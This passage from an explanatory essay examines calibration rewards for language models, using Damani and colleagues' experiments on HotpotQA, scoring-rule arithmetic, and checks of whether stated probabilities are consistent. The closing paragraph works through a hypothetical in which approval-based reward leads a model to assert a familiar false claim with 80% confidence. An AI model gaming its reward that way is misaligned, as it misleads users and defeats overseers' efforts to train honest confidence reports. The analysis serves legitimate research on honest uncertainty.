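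The probe that Damani and colleagues tested was nearly uninformative. Its ECE on HotpotQA was only 0.10, but its squared error was 0.24, about the same as assigning 63% to every answer. The model trained with the calibration reward had a squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for assigning 62% to every answer. Its probabilities were informative, but less so than its ECE of 0.03 might suggest.

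The calibration reward does favour the informative model. In the 60% example, always stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while giving each of the two kinds of answer its own accurate probability earns 0.45. Under a proper scoring rule, the best policy is to state probabilities that reflect all the information the model has about its accuracy, so a model that can identify its doubtful answers loses reward by giving every answer the same probability. But always stating 100% would earn 0.20, so lowering every stated probability to 60% achieves nearly two thirds of the possible improvement. Training that stops early could therefore capture most of the improvement without teaching the model to distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones.

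### Outcomes and the model's own confidence

The reward compares stated probabilities with outcomes rather than with the model's beliefs. Suppose a model dates Newcomen's engine to 1698 in every sample, and gets 40% of similar questions right. The calibration reward would teach it to say 40%, whereas training it to match its stated confidence to how often its samples agree would teach it to sound certain. If faithfulness is measured against that agreement, saying 40% scores only 0.4.

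But 40% could still be an honest report. Someone who always remembers the same year, but knows she is often wrong about dates, would be honest to say she is only 40% sure. If a model's confidence means its best estimate of its accuracy, rather than how consistently it answers, the calibration reward encourages faithful reports. As with trained hedges, though, that estimate may come from the type of question rather than from anything specific to the answer.

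Damani and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. They sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the probabilities the model stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. When only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 100%, but on other datasets they often exceeded it. The model was sometimes highly confident in contradictory answers, so those probabilities can't all be accurate reports of one coherent estimate.

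### Advice that no program can check

These experiments used questions with short, known answers. Damani and colleagues restricted their maths training to problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checking program could make training unstable. Many requests for advice have no such answer. A program can't check whether someone should change careers, and the outcome may take years to appear.

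If developers used human approval instead of correctness, the same derivation would apply, but p would be the probability that a rater accepts the answer. Suppose raters accept a familiar but false claim 80% of the time and an unfamiliar true one 50% of the time. With stated probabilities that match these rates, the false claim would earn 0.64 on average and the true one 0.25, so the model would maximize its reward by making the false claim and saying it was 80% sure.
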